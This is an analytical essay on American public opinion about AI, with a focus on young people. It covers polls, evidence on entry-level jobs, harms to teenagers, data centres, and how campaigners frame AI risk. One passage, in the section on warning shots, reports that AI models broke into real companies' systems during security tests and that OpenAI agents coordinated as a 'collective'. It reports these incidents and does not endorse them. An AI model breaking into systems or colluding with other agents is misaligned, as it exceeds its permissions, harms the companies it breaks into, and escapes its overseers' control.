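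### Pace, regulation and a pause

Polls differ on which age group most wants AI to slow down. Pew found almost no difference by age in February 2026, but in May YouGov found that 64% of under-30s thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people over 65. A third of under-30s called the pace about right, more than in any other age group. In another poll by YouGov (2026) about three weeks later, 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

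In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16% of respondents chose "not sure." YouGov's first May poll apparently didn't offer that option, since the shares for "too fast," "about right" and "too slow" add up to 100%. Older people, who are more often unsure about AI, may have chosen "too fast" when they had to pick an answer.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because another poll with almost no undecided answers gave the opposite result. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI, and 64% thought it too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Under-30s were more concerned than people aged 60 and over (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Fox News likewise found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were more likely than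 those over 65 to favour slow, careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries such as China.

Opinion may have shifted between May and September, when warnings about AI agents were in the news. Sampling may also matter, because NORC and Pew recruit their panels at random, whereas YouGov pays people who sign up. Young people who sign up may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. The CBS poll in which the young were less worried about job losses also came from YouGov. But a tech-friendly sample would not explain why YouGov found under-30s more worried than older people about jobs they relied on.

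The same May poll also found some optimism among young people. Among under-30s, 45% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people over 45. A third of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, against 19% of people aged 45 to 64, although pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. Some young people may expect the economy to grow while their own careers suffer. But the hopeful and the worried are perhaps more often different people, since 74% of Americans who were very worried about those jobs were pessimistic about AI overall.

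The generations largely agree that the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, between 82% and 87% of people in each generation who had an opinion said this. The share of all respondents was lower in the Silent Generation (55%) than in Generation Z (78%) because 36% of the Silent Generation had no opinion. Party made much more difference than age, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanting more regulation.

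Quinnipiac found a similar pattern when it asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. In Generation Z, 52% said no, compared with 19% of the Silent Generation, but 76% of the Silent Generation said they did not know enough to judge. Among those who gave a view, about nine in ten people in every generation felt unrepresented. Young adults may therefore be easier to recruit for a campaign against AI companies simply because more of them already have an opinion.

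Fewer Americans support pausing AI development than regulating it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of adults said AI companies in the United States should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that delays development. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

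It is unclear whether young adults support stopping advanced AI more than older people do. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, older people were slightly more supportive of slowing or banning it, but young people have become much more concerned since then. The "AI freeze" that students demanded in October 2026 may therefore have had only minority support among people their own age.

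### How much AI matters compared with other issues

Very few young Americans name AI as the national issue that concerns them most. In its spring 2026 survey of 2,018 people aged 18 to 29, Harvard IOP found that 28% named an economic issue, 17% war or the military, 10% government or democracy and 9% immigration. None of the published categories, which go down to 1%, is AI. Any mentions of AI must be among the 11% of miscellaneous answers, and were probably too few to get their own category. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but only 1% gave that answer.

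A question about the single most important issue can miss concerns that people rank lower. In the same survey, only 2% named the environment or global warming, yet 35% called long-term changes in the climate "an urgent crisis requiring immediate action", and 26% said these changes put them personally at a lot of risk. AI could also matter to many young people even if none of them rank it first. Harvard's list of eight possible crises did not include AI, so we can't use the survey to compare concern about AI with concern about climate change or rising prices, which 46% called an urgent crisis.

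AI seems far more important to people when a pollster raises the subject. Fortune reports that in the September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose these goals over other priorities. The two surveys also covered different age groups, and Harvard conducted its survey almost six months earlier, before the autumn's warnings about AI agents. AI was near the bottom of young people's lists in the Harvard survey, but it may have moved up since then.

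## When harm is visible enough to become a grievance

A harm becomes a grievance when people notice it, judge it unjust and blame someone for it. The process can stop at any of these points. A graduate whose application goes unanswered may not realize that software now does the work she applied for. If she does realize it, she may accept it as normal economic change, or resent it without knowing whether to blame the employer, the software company or the central bank.

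### Why some hazards alarm people more than others

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on 18 characteristics. Many of the ratings were correlated, so two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards. People rated a hazard high on "dread" if they felt unable to control it, thought it could kill many people at once, or believed its risks fell on people who got few of its benefits. They rated it high on "unknown" if it was new, hard to observe, slow to do harm or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strongly people wanted it to be strictly regulated.

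Catastrophic AI risk has nearly all of these features, which may help explain why so many Americans tell pollsters they worry about it. But a hazard that is hard to observe and slow to do harm has no victims to point to, so it can frighten people and still produce few grievances. Slovic's two dimensions also cannot explain why a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old judge the same hazard differently, because they describe average ratings of different hazards.

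Slovic argued that an accident's effect on the public depends on what people think it reveals about the future. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but many Americans took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own reactors. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) built on this idea to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. In this account, the journalists, campaigners and officials who pass on news of a hazard can amplify or dampen the response to it.

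### Sudden grievances and moral shocks

The sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) studied the communities around Three Mile Island and called the nuclear accident there a "suddenly imposed grievance". Residents had lived beside the plant for years without much protest. Within days of the accident, roughly 150,000 people left their homes, and many came back angry. The accident had a date, a place and an obvious culprit, the utility that ran the plant.

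Mobilization took more than a sudden shock. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of disputes over radioactive waste, quotes Walsh's observation that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available", as the anti-nuclear movement's was in 1979. It adds that people worry particularly about man-made hazards because they believe someone understands and could control them. In *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (1988), Cable, Walsh and Warland compared activists from four local groups formed after the accident and found that they had taken two separate paths into protest despite the shared shock.

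*Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (Jasper and Poulsen, 1995) describes a related process. A "moral shock" is an event or piece of information that outrages people so much that they are inclined to act, even if they know nobody in the movement. Unlike Walsh's residents, they need not have been harmed themselves, and a photograph of a laboratory animal can be enough. In Jasper and Poulsen's survey of protesters, animal rights protesters were less likely than anti-nuclear protesters to credit family, friends or earlier activism with bringing them in. However, a survey of protesters leaves out people who were shocked by the same photograph but did not act. *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* (Wrenn, 2013) reviewed the research and concluded that depictions of suffering help only some of the time.

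Many sociologists doubt that grievances explain much. McCarthy and Zald, in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), criticized earlier scholars for assuming that movements grow and decline with people's frustrations. Because discontent is much more common than protest, they explained movements by their money, organization and leadership instead. Walsh's work suggests that a sudden grievance can still explain why protest starts in a particular month, which long-standing discontent cannot do.

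The 1986 Chernobyl disaster made it possible to test that reply because it affected several countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the protest that followed in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and argued that political conditions explained the differences better than the disaster or people's discontent did. A sudden grievance may therefore help explain when people protest, but not why protest differs between countries.

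### Entry-level work

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI harms young workers. The three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They ranked occupations by "exposure", meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and compared employment by age. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms.

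In a revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 instead of 110, taking November 2022 as 100). The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in exposed occupations grew by about 10%, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy.

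Employment among young people weakened because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms forced more of them out. Departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The employment losses were concentrated in occupations where people used the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people used it mainly to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested whether other differences between occupations could account for it, using firms with records back to 2018. The table gives the gap in employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

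| Differences held constant | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Accounting for education halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. That could mean something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt the job market for graduates. But graduates also tend to do the textbook work that AI does best, so holding education constant may remove part of AI's own effect. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

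The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in that sample but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could easily have been due to chance.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates caused most of the damage to young people's employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their objections can be checked. Job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized around a chatbot. Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell in parallel, although AI that replaced beginners should have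 reduced junior posts faster.

They add that a general hiring freeze can look like an attack on the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, no 22-year-olds arrive, and the 22-to-25 group loses a quarter of its members while every other age group stays the same size.

In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect employment but dispute that rates explain why beginners in exposed jobs did so much worse. The gap kept widening after rates peaked. It also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start at more varied ages and a hiring freeze should distort the figures less. Their test for interest rates is imperfect, though, because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020.

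Remote work may be another cause, since managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. In the table above, it plays a much smaller role in the gap between occupations, which is a different outcome from unemployment.

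*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It also notes that, with extra controls, the fall in young people's employment became notable only in 2024, when AI was good enough to be a plausible cause. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) points out that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are less likely to do work exposed to AI.

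The newest study covers the summer of 2026, when the first class to graduate into widespread workplace AI was looking for jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in these graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Unemployment figures can miss some of the harm, since a graduate who trained as a programmer but waits tables counts as employed.

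AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring, and a larger part since 2024 than before, but a partial and uncertain cause is a weak basis for blame. A firm that doesn't advertise a job also sends no dismissal letter and leaves no identifiable victim. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes employers who use AI for beginners' tasks from those who stop hiring because they are unsure what AI will do. A rejected applicant cannot tell which happened, or whether either did. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate interviewed for NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), had sent about 450 applications and received no offers.

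### Measured and perceived job losses

Many young people already believe that people are losing jobs to AI. In an Axios-Generation Lab poll that Talev reported, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% said it had happened to them.

Those two figures are compatible. If 3% of young people had lost a job to AI, and cases were spread at random, there would be a 26% chance that a group made up of one person and nine acquaintances included at least one case. A single layoff can therefore alarm a whole circle of friends. Although the 27% is a poor estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed, it may be a good estimate of how many young people feel that the harm is close to them.

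The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon also found a figure of about 3% when he polled 1,250 employed American adults in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). In the same poll, 9% credited AI with a promotion. Because Dixon polled only people with jobs, he missed anyone who had lost one and not found another. Neither poll counted people who had never been hired, the group that suffered most of the damage according to the payroll evidence. Respondents were also guessing at employers' motives. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) quotes a freelance writer who had recently lost her job and suspected that AI had played a role, but did not know.

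People can be angry about a harm they only suspect. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Anger is closer to a grievance than the unease found in most polls, since people are usually angry at someone. The oldest respondents were the angriest, and the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that the job market might be the reason, though the survey did not establish this. More than two-thirds of respondents did not report anger.

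### Harms to pupils and teenagers

AI can damage learning without the learner noticing. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students in Turkey a chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on an exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. A pupil whose homework marks are rising has little reason to complain, and one who notices the harm may blame herself for using the chatbot or her school for allowing it.

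Sexual deepfakes, fake images that put a real person's face on a naked body, have unmistakable victims. In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used AI to make such images of girls there. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, then campaigned for new laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found in *In Deep Trouble* (2024) that 15% of US high-school students had heard of such images of someone connected with their school.

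People usually first blame the classmate who made a sexual deepfake. The companies that offer "nudifying" apps are more distant and often anonymous. Victims also have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity may lead more people to look for the images. Even so, Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The law gave victims a remedy against particular images but placed no new requirements on most of the AI industry.

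Families have sued AI companies over teenage suicides, blaming them directly for the deaths. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both families said that a chatbot had made their child dependent on it and failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility, and it is hard to prove what caused any suicide. But the child and the company are named in each case, and anyone can read the written record of the conversations and be horrified by it.

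These cases come closer to a moral shock than any other AI harm, but the people they have most visibly mobilized are parents. A teenager who is fond of a chatbot may see the same story as an attempt to take the chatbot away.

### Data centres

A data centre's neighbours can see it, hear it and look up who owns it, but few people live near one. Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) write in *Think people hate AI now?* that most Americans dislike data centres even though the vast majority are little affected by them materially. They expect much greater anger if AI takes people's jobs, because people would then hold AI companies responsible for their own loss.

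A visible target may matter more than that prediction implies. Opponents of a data centre can attend a planning meeting and ask officials to refuse a permit, whereas an unemployed graduate has no equivalent meeting. People may also dislike data centres because of other complaints about AI or big technology companies that are harder to direct at anyone.

### Making catastrophic risk visible before a catastrophe

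Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk expect public opinion to change after a "warning shot", an event in which AI visibly does serious but limited damage. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1979 nuclear accident as a guide. Americans became more worried about nuclear power afterward and successfully demanded more regulation. The essay recommends influencing the media before a warning shot happens, perhaps with realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident.

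In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Investigators of an incident at the AI company Hugging Face also found that OpenAI's agents had worked together as a "collective", according to Jackson and colleagues. These events made loss of control less hypothetical, and the developers were easy to identify. But the known victims were companies, break-ins of this kind are difficult to photograph, and the public learned of most of them from statements about test procedures.

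Polls show little sign that the incidents changed many people's minds. Quinnipiac's September question about threats to human survival has no earlier result for comparison. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in Pew's February poll and the Associated Press and NORC poll in September. Their wording differed, so the comparison could miss a small change, but a large one is unlikely. The incidents also cannot explain most of the rise in young adults' worry, because Pew measured it in June, before most of the disclosures.

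Climate change offers more evidence on whether people respond to early signs of a larger danger. *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019), by Peter Howe and colleagues, reviewed 73 papers and found mixed results, with some evidence that hot or extreme weather weakly affects opinion. David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor (2016) found that Americans became slightly more concerned about climate change after extreme weather, but only if the weather was recent.

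Disasters can affect what people do as well as what they say, though not everywhere. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that wildfires in California raised support for environmental ballot measures by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within about five kilometres. The effect was mostly in Democratic areas, with almost none in Republican areas. Voting is also much easier than joining a protest, so this result is weak evidence about whether a disaster would lead people to protest.

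The difference may lie in what people think caused the disaster. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) combined weather records with surveys of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Living where extreme weather had struck mostly did not predict support for climate policies, but people who believed climate change had made such weather worse were more supportive. That belief may partly follow from their existing political views. An AI accident could divide people in the same way. Those who already fear a loss of control could see it as a warning, while others could blame a company's careless security.

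## How campaigners turn a risk into a cause people join

Because people can blame the same harm on different causes, campaigners compete to explain it. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide this work into three tasks. Campaigners identify a problem and who or what caused it, propose a remedy and a way to achieve it, and give people a reason to act themselves instead of leaving it to others. The first two tasks win agreement, but without the third, campaigners can persuade most of a country and still see few people turn up, as the Dutch peace movement did.

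The tasks affect each other. What campaigners blame for a danger limits which remedies seem reasonable, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about its cause. Benford found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s fell out over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. He also found that stressing how severe and urgent the threat was weakened activists' own belief that they could do anything about it. To overcome this, they described protest as a duty. Campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction may face the same difficulty.

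Gamson (1992) argued in *Talking Politics* that people become indignant about suffering, and see it as an injustice, only if they think "motivated human actors" bear some responsibility for it. Without an adversary, the target of a protest tends to remain an abstraction, such as hunger or war. Gamson also claimed that every frame that supports collective action includes a sense of injustice. Benford and Snow found little support for that claim, because many religious and self-help movements seem to lack one. But they found injustice frames in most kinds of movement that seek political or economic change, as campaigns to regulate AI do.

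### What makes a frame persuasive

According to Benford and Snow, a frame persuades people if they find it credible and it matters in their lives. Credibility depends on whether campaigners act consistently with what they say, whether people can point to evidence, and whether they trust the speaker. To gain that trust, peace groups in the 1980s recruited former members of the defence establishment to speak at rallies. A frame matters more to people when it fits their values, their daily experience and the familiar stories of their culture. Much of this was still hypothesis in 2000, partly because few researchers had studied frames that failed.

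Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, tested two of these ideas at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. She broke the organizers' leaflets into 583 claims, then checked how many of 5,495 protesters gave the same claims in their own words when asked why they had come, who was to blame and what should be done. When organizers blamed a specific person, party or organization, about 35% of protesters did too, compared with 22% for a general group such as "banks" and 13% for an abstract cause such as "the economic system". Protesters were also more likely to give the organizers' claims about daily life (13%) than their abstract or technical ones (7%).

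Two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts illustrate the difference. In Amsterdam in 2010, organizers talked mostly about the country's knowledge economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague eight months later, they warned that students would no longer be able to afford internships or time abroad, and they blamed a minister by name and the Christian Democrats in his government. Ketelaars found that the protesters' reasons matched the organizers' more closely in The Hague. But she surveyed only people who attended, so her results don't show which arguments led them to attend.

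### The claim that older people are spending the young's future

In 2019, the 16-year-old climate activist Greta Thunberg told world leaders at the United Nations, "You have stolen my dreams and my childhood." She blamed adults in power for using up the safe climate that young people would need, and called on them to cut emissions at once. Trott (2024) interviewed American climate activists aged 15 to 17 and found reasons to act in how they described themselves. They called themselves both the "next generation", which faces greater risks, and the "last generation", a phrase activists commonly use for the last people able to prevent the worst.

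The frame is credible partly because young people use it. A 16-year-old can expect to live through the warming that scientists forecast for the 2070s, did little to cause it and cannot vote. The frame's weakness is that it blames "older people" as a group, including pensioners who never had any influence over energy policy, some of whom join climate marches. Critics accused young activists of antagonizing their elders. Unruh (2019), in *We Want to Fight Climate Change With You, Not Against You*, replied that this misunderstood what the activists wanted. Thunberg was addressing people who held office, so her complaint was more about power than age.

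Blaming older generations is less convincing for AI than for climate change. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are in their early forties, and Americans over 65 are about as worried about AI as those under 30. Older people also haven't spent decades benefiting from AI at the expense of the young, as they arguably have from fossil fuels. AI campaigners mostly blame companies instead.

### The frames that AI campaigners use

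The main AI frames can be divided into the same three tasks:

| Frame | Diagnosis | Remedy | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost careers | Companies build AI to replace workers | Protect workers and share the gains | Your own job is at risk |
| Child safety | Companies sell chatbots that harm children | Safety tests, liability and age limits | Children need protection |
| Corporate power | A few executives decide how society uses AI | Public control and limits on lobbying | Citizens should decide |
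| Environmental cost | Data centres raise bills and emissions | Restrict construction and energy use | Your home and climate are at risk |
| Dignity in education | AI weakens people's ability to think | Limit its use in learning | Your mind is worth developing |
| Extinction | Companies are racing to build AI they may not control | Slow or stop development | Everyone could die |

Irreplaceable, the group behind the October 2026 walkout, combines nearly all of these approaches. On its website, it blames "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" for lost jobs, less safe children and higher electricity bills. It promises to win "a say", meaning that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI is used; "a stake", meaning an economy that works for everyone; and "a slowdown", meaning preventing AI systems that threaten human existence.

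The lost-careers frame is the closest to young people's experience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tells readers that AI companies "want to replace you" and ultimately to sell employers a cheaper substitute. But people do not always see a career problem as a political one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that Americans in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Campaigners therefore have to persuade them that someone else is responsible.

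Child safety campaigners have so far mobilized mainly parents. They treat teenagers as people to protect rather than as potential protest leaders, and some of their proposed remedies, such as age limits on chatbots, would restrict what teenagers can do.

The slogan "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" sums up the corporate-power frame. When more than 90 organizations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose President Trump's AI policies, the AI Now Institute described the White House's approach as promoting AI "used on us, not by us". Tech Oversight (2026), an American advocacy group, made the narrower demand that candidates reject support from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. Candidates can do that immediately, and voters can check whether they did.

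Environmental campaigners have often struggled to connect their cause to everyday life. In Ketelaars's study, 18% of the problems and solutions in environmental leaflets concerned daily life, compared with 61% in leaflets against spending cuts. Data centres make that connection easier because campaigners can talk about a neighbour's electricity bill. Irreplaceable's walkout page mentions "our backyards" as well as the climate. Its partners include the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group.

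The education frame is less developed, even though most Generation Z adults in the United States think AI does more harm than good in education. *Technofascists Want AI to Infiltrate Our Lives* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, lists the erosion of critical thinking alongside mass surveillance and war, and urges readers to press lawmakers for restrictions. Campaigners still have to decide whether to blame companies for marketing AI tools to students or schools for adopting them, because the two problems call for different remedies.

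Campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction rely on statements by people who build AI as evidence of the danger. The group Irreplaceable quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The group also cites the nuclear freeze movement of 1982 to persuade readers that protest can reduce such a danger.

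### How opponents respond

Supporters of faster AI development also use frames, such as the claim that campaigners exaggerate the dangers and so deny people the benefits. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an essay from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that a bad law in a single state could stifle AI development across the country. It calls for Congress to override state laws that limit AI development, and for governments to restrict harmful uses of AI. This frame may appeal to the many young people who expect AI to bring broad economic gains, even as they worry about their own careers.

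Others argue that the United States must stay ahead of China, which makes any slowdown look dangerous. That argument seems less persuasive to young voters, who favoured careful development more than the oldest voters did in the Fox News poll.

A third response is that someone has manufactured the alarm. In *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, Greenfield (2026) concedes that there are good reasons to worry about AI but calls the campaign against it an "instant moral panic". He notes that Senator Bernie Sanders held an event with Chinese professors who had worked on their country's AI governance. That event does not show that China directs the campaign, and Americans' worry about AI had already risen sharply by 2023.

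Opponents can also influence how campaigners present themselves. Benford and Snow write that Chinese students in 1989 expected their government to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they asked for reform and stressed self-sacrifice and devotion to the community. Irreplaceable similarly describes a future in which AI speeds up science and expands creativity, which makes it harder to dismiss the group as anti-technology.

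### Experiments on AI messages

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly from the United States and some from the United Kingdom. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short summaries about catastrophic AI risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

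Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. There was no such difference in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

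*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites this study to argue that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. The evidence for that is weaker, because the first experiment found that catastrophic headlines also raised belief in AI's ability to cause present harms, but the third did not clearly confirm it. The experiments measured what individuals believed shortly after reading a few headlines, so they cannot show whether warnings of extinction draw the attention of lawmakers, journalists or donors away from present harms, which is part of what the critics fear.

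Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues report results by age. They tested which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 American adults 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

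Responses differed somewhat by age. People over 65, especially those with adult children, responded most to messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 were more receptive than others to mental health. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes, which contradicts the researchers' summary that it did worst "across all demographics". That result probably comes from little more than 100 people, so it is weak evidence that the youngest adults are more open to warnings of extinction.

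The test made people choose between messages, so it can show that the message about jobs beat the one about extinction, but not that either would get anyone to act. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, including the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilize the public on AI. They also ran the test almost a year before the widely reported warnings of September 2026, which may have made extinction a more persuasive theme.

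There is even less evidence about messengers. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 American adults with those of 100 prominent people in AI chosen by *Time* magazine. Younger figures, academics and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's. However, women and people of colour on the list often held different views from the same groups in the public, so a young spokesperson may not share young people's concerns either. The study measured agreement, not trust or persuasion. No published experiment seems to compare young and old messengers on AI, or to test whether a message gets young people to a protest.

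### Whether to combine present harms and extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to campaign on extinction and present harms together. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* discusses their editorial as part of a wider effort to sideline the subject. By 2026, many campaigners were combining the two. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told Wright that the most pressing risks were "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" (*America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, 2026).

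One reason to combine several problems in a campaign is that more people can find a cause they care about. The sociologists Gerhards and Rucht, whom Benford and Snow cite, proposed that a frame covering more problems can mobilize more groups, provided campaigners can plausibly connect the problems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, Christian organizations and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue that had put Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side.

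Laws against present harms might also help prevent catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over teenage suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. Bell's *AI Insight Forum Statement* to the US Senate made a similar case on behalf of Fidutam, a group whose members include low-income young people. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that lawmakers might stop at parental controls or age limits, which would do nothing about a loss of human control over AI.

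Broadening a campaign makes its message less clear. In their review of research on culture and social movements, Polletta and Chen (2011) report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to persuade people to join. Ketelaars found that each extra claim in a leaflet reduced the share of protesters who mentioned any particular claim by about 4.5%. At that rate, adding ten claims would cut the share by more than a third. Part of the drop occurs because people write down only a few reasons, however long the leaflet is. Benford and Snow also cite movements that took on new issues and then argued more among themselves about ideological purity and turf.

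Some of the demands conflict. A union might accept AI if employers shared the profits, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone would not. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), wants strict regulation that does not undermine open-source models. Campaigners who fear a loss of control have reason to oppose open-source releases of powerful models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

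There is also tension between urgency and strategy. The October walkout demanded an immediate freeze, but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* describes building a coalition in 2027 and winning binding federal rules by January 2030. That timetable may be realistic for a new law, but it is slow for people who think AI could kill everyone within a decade, and supporters may notice the mismatch.

A campaign can limit the confusion by making many complaints but only one demand. Blaming the same few companies for lost jobs, unsafe chatbots and the risk of extinction plausibly connects the complaints, and the demand "Freeze AI" is short enough to remember. In Ketelaars's study, 49% of protesters repeated a demonstration's central message, while 13% repeated a secondary one. But a clear demand is not necessarily popular, and far more Americans want AI regulated than stopped.

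### When AI executives call for a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of two AI companies made statements similar to those of their critics. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable put both statements on its walkout page.

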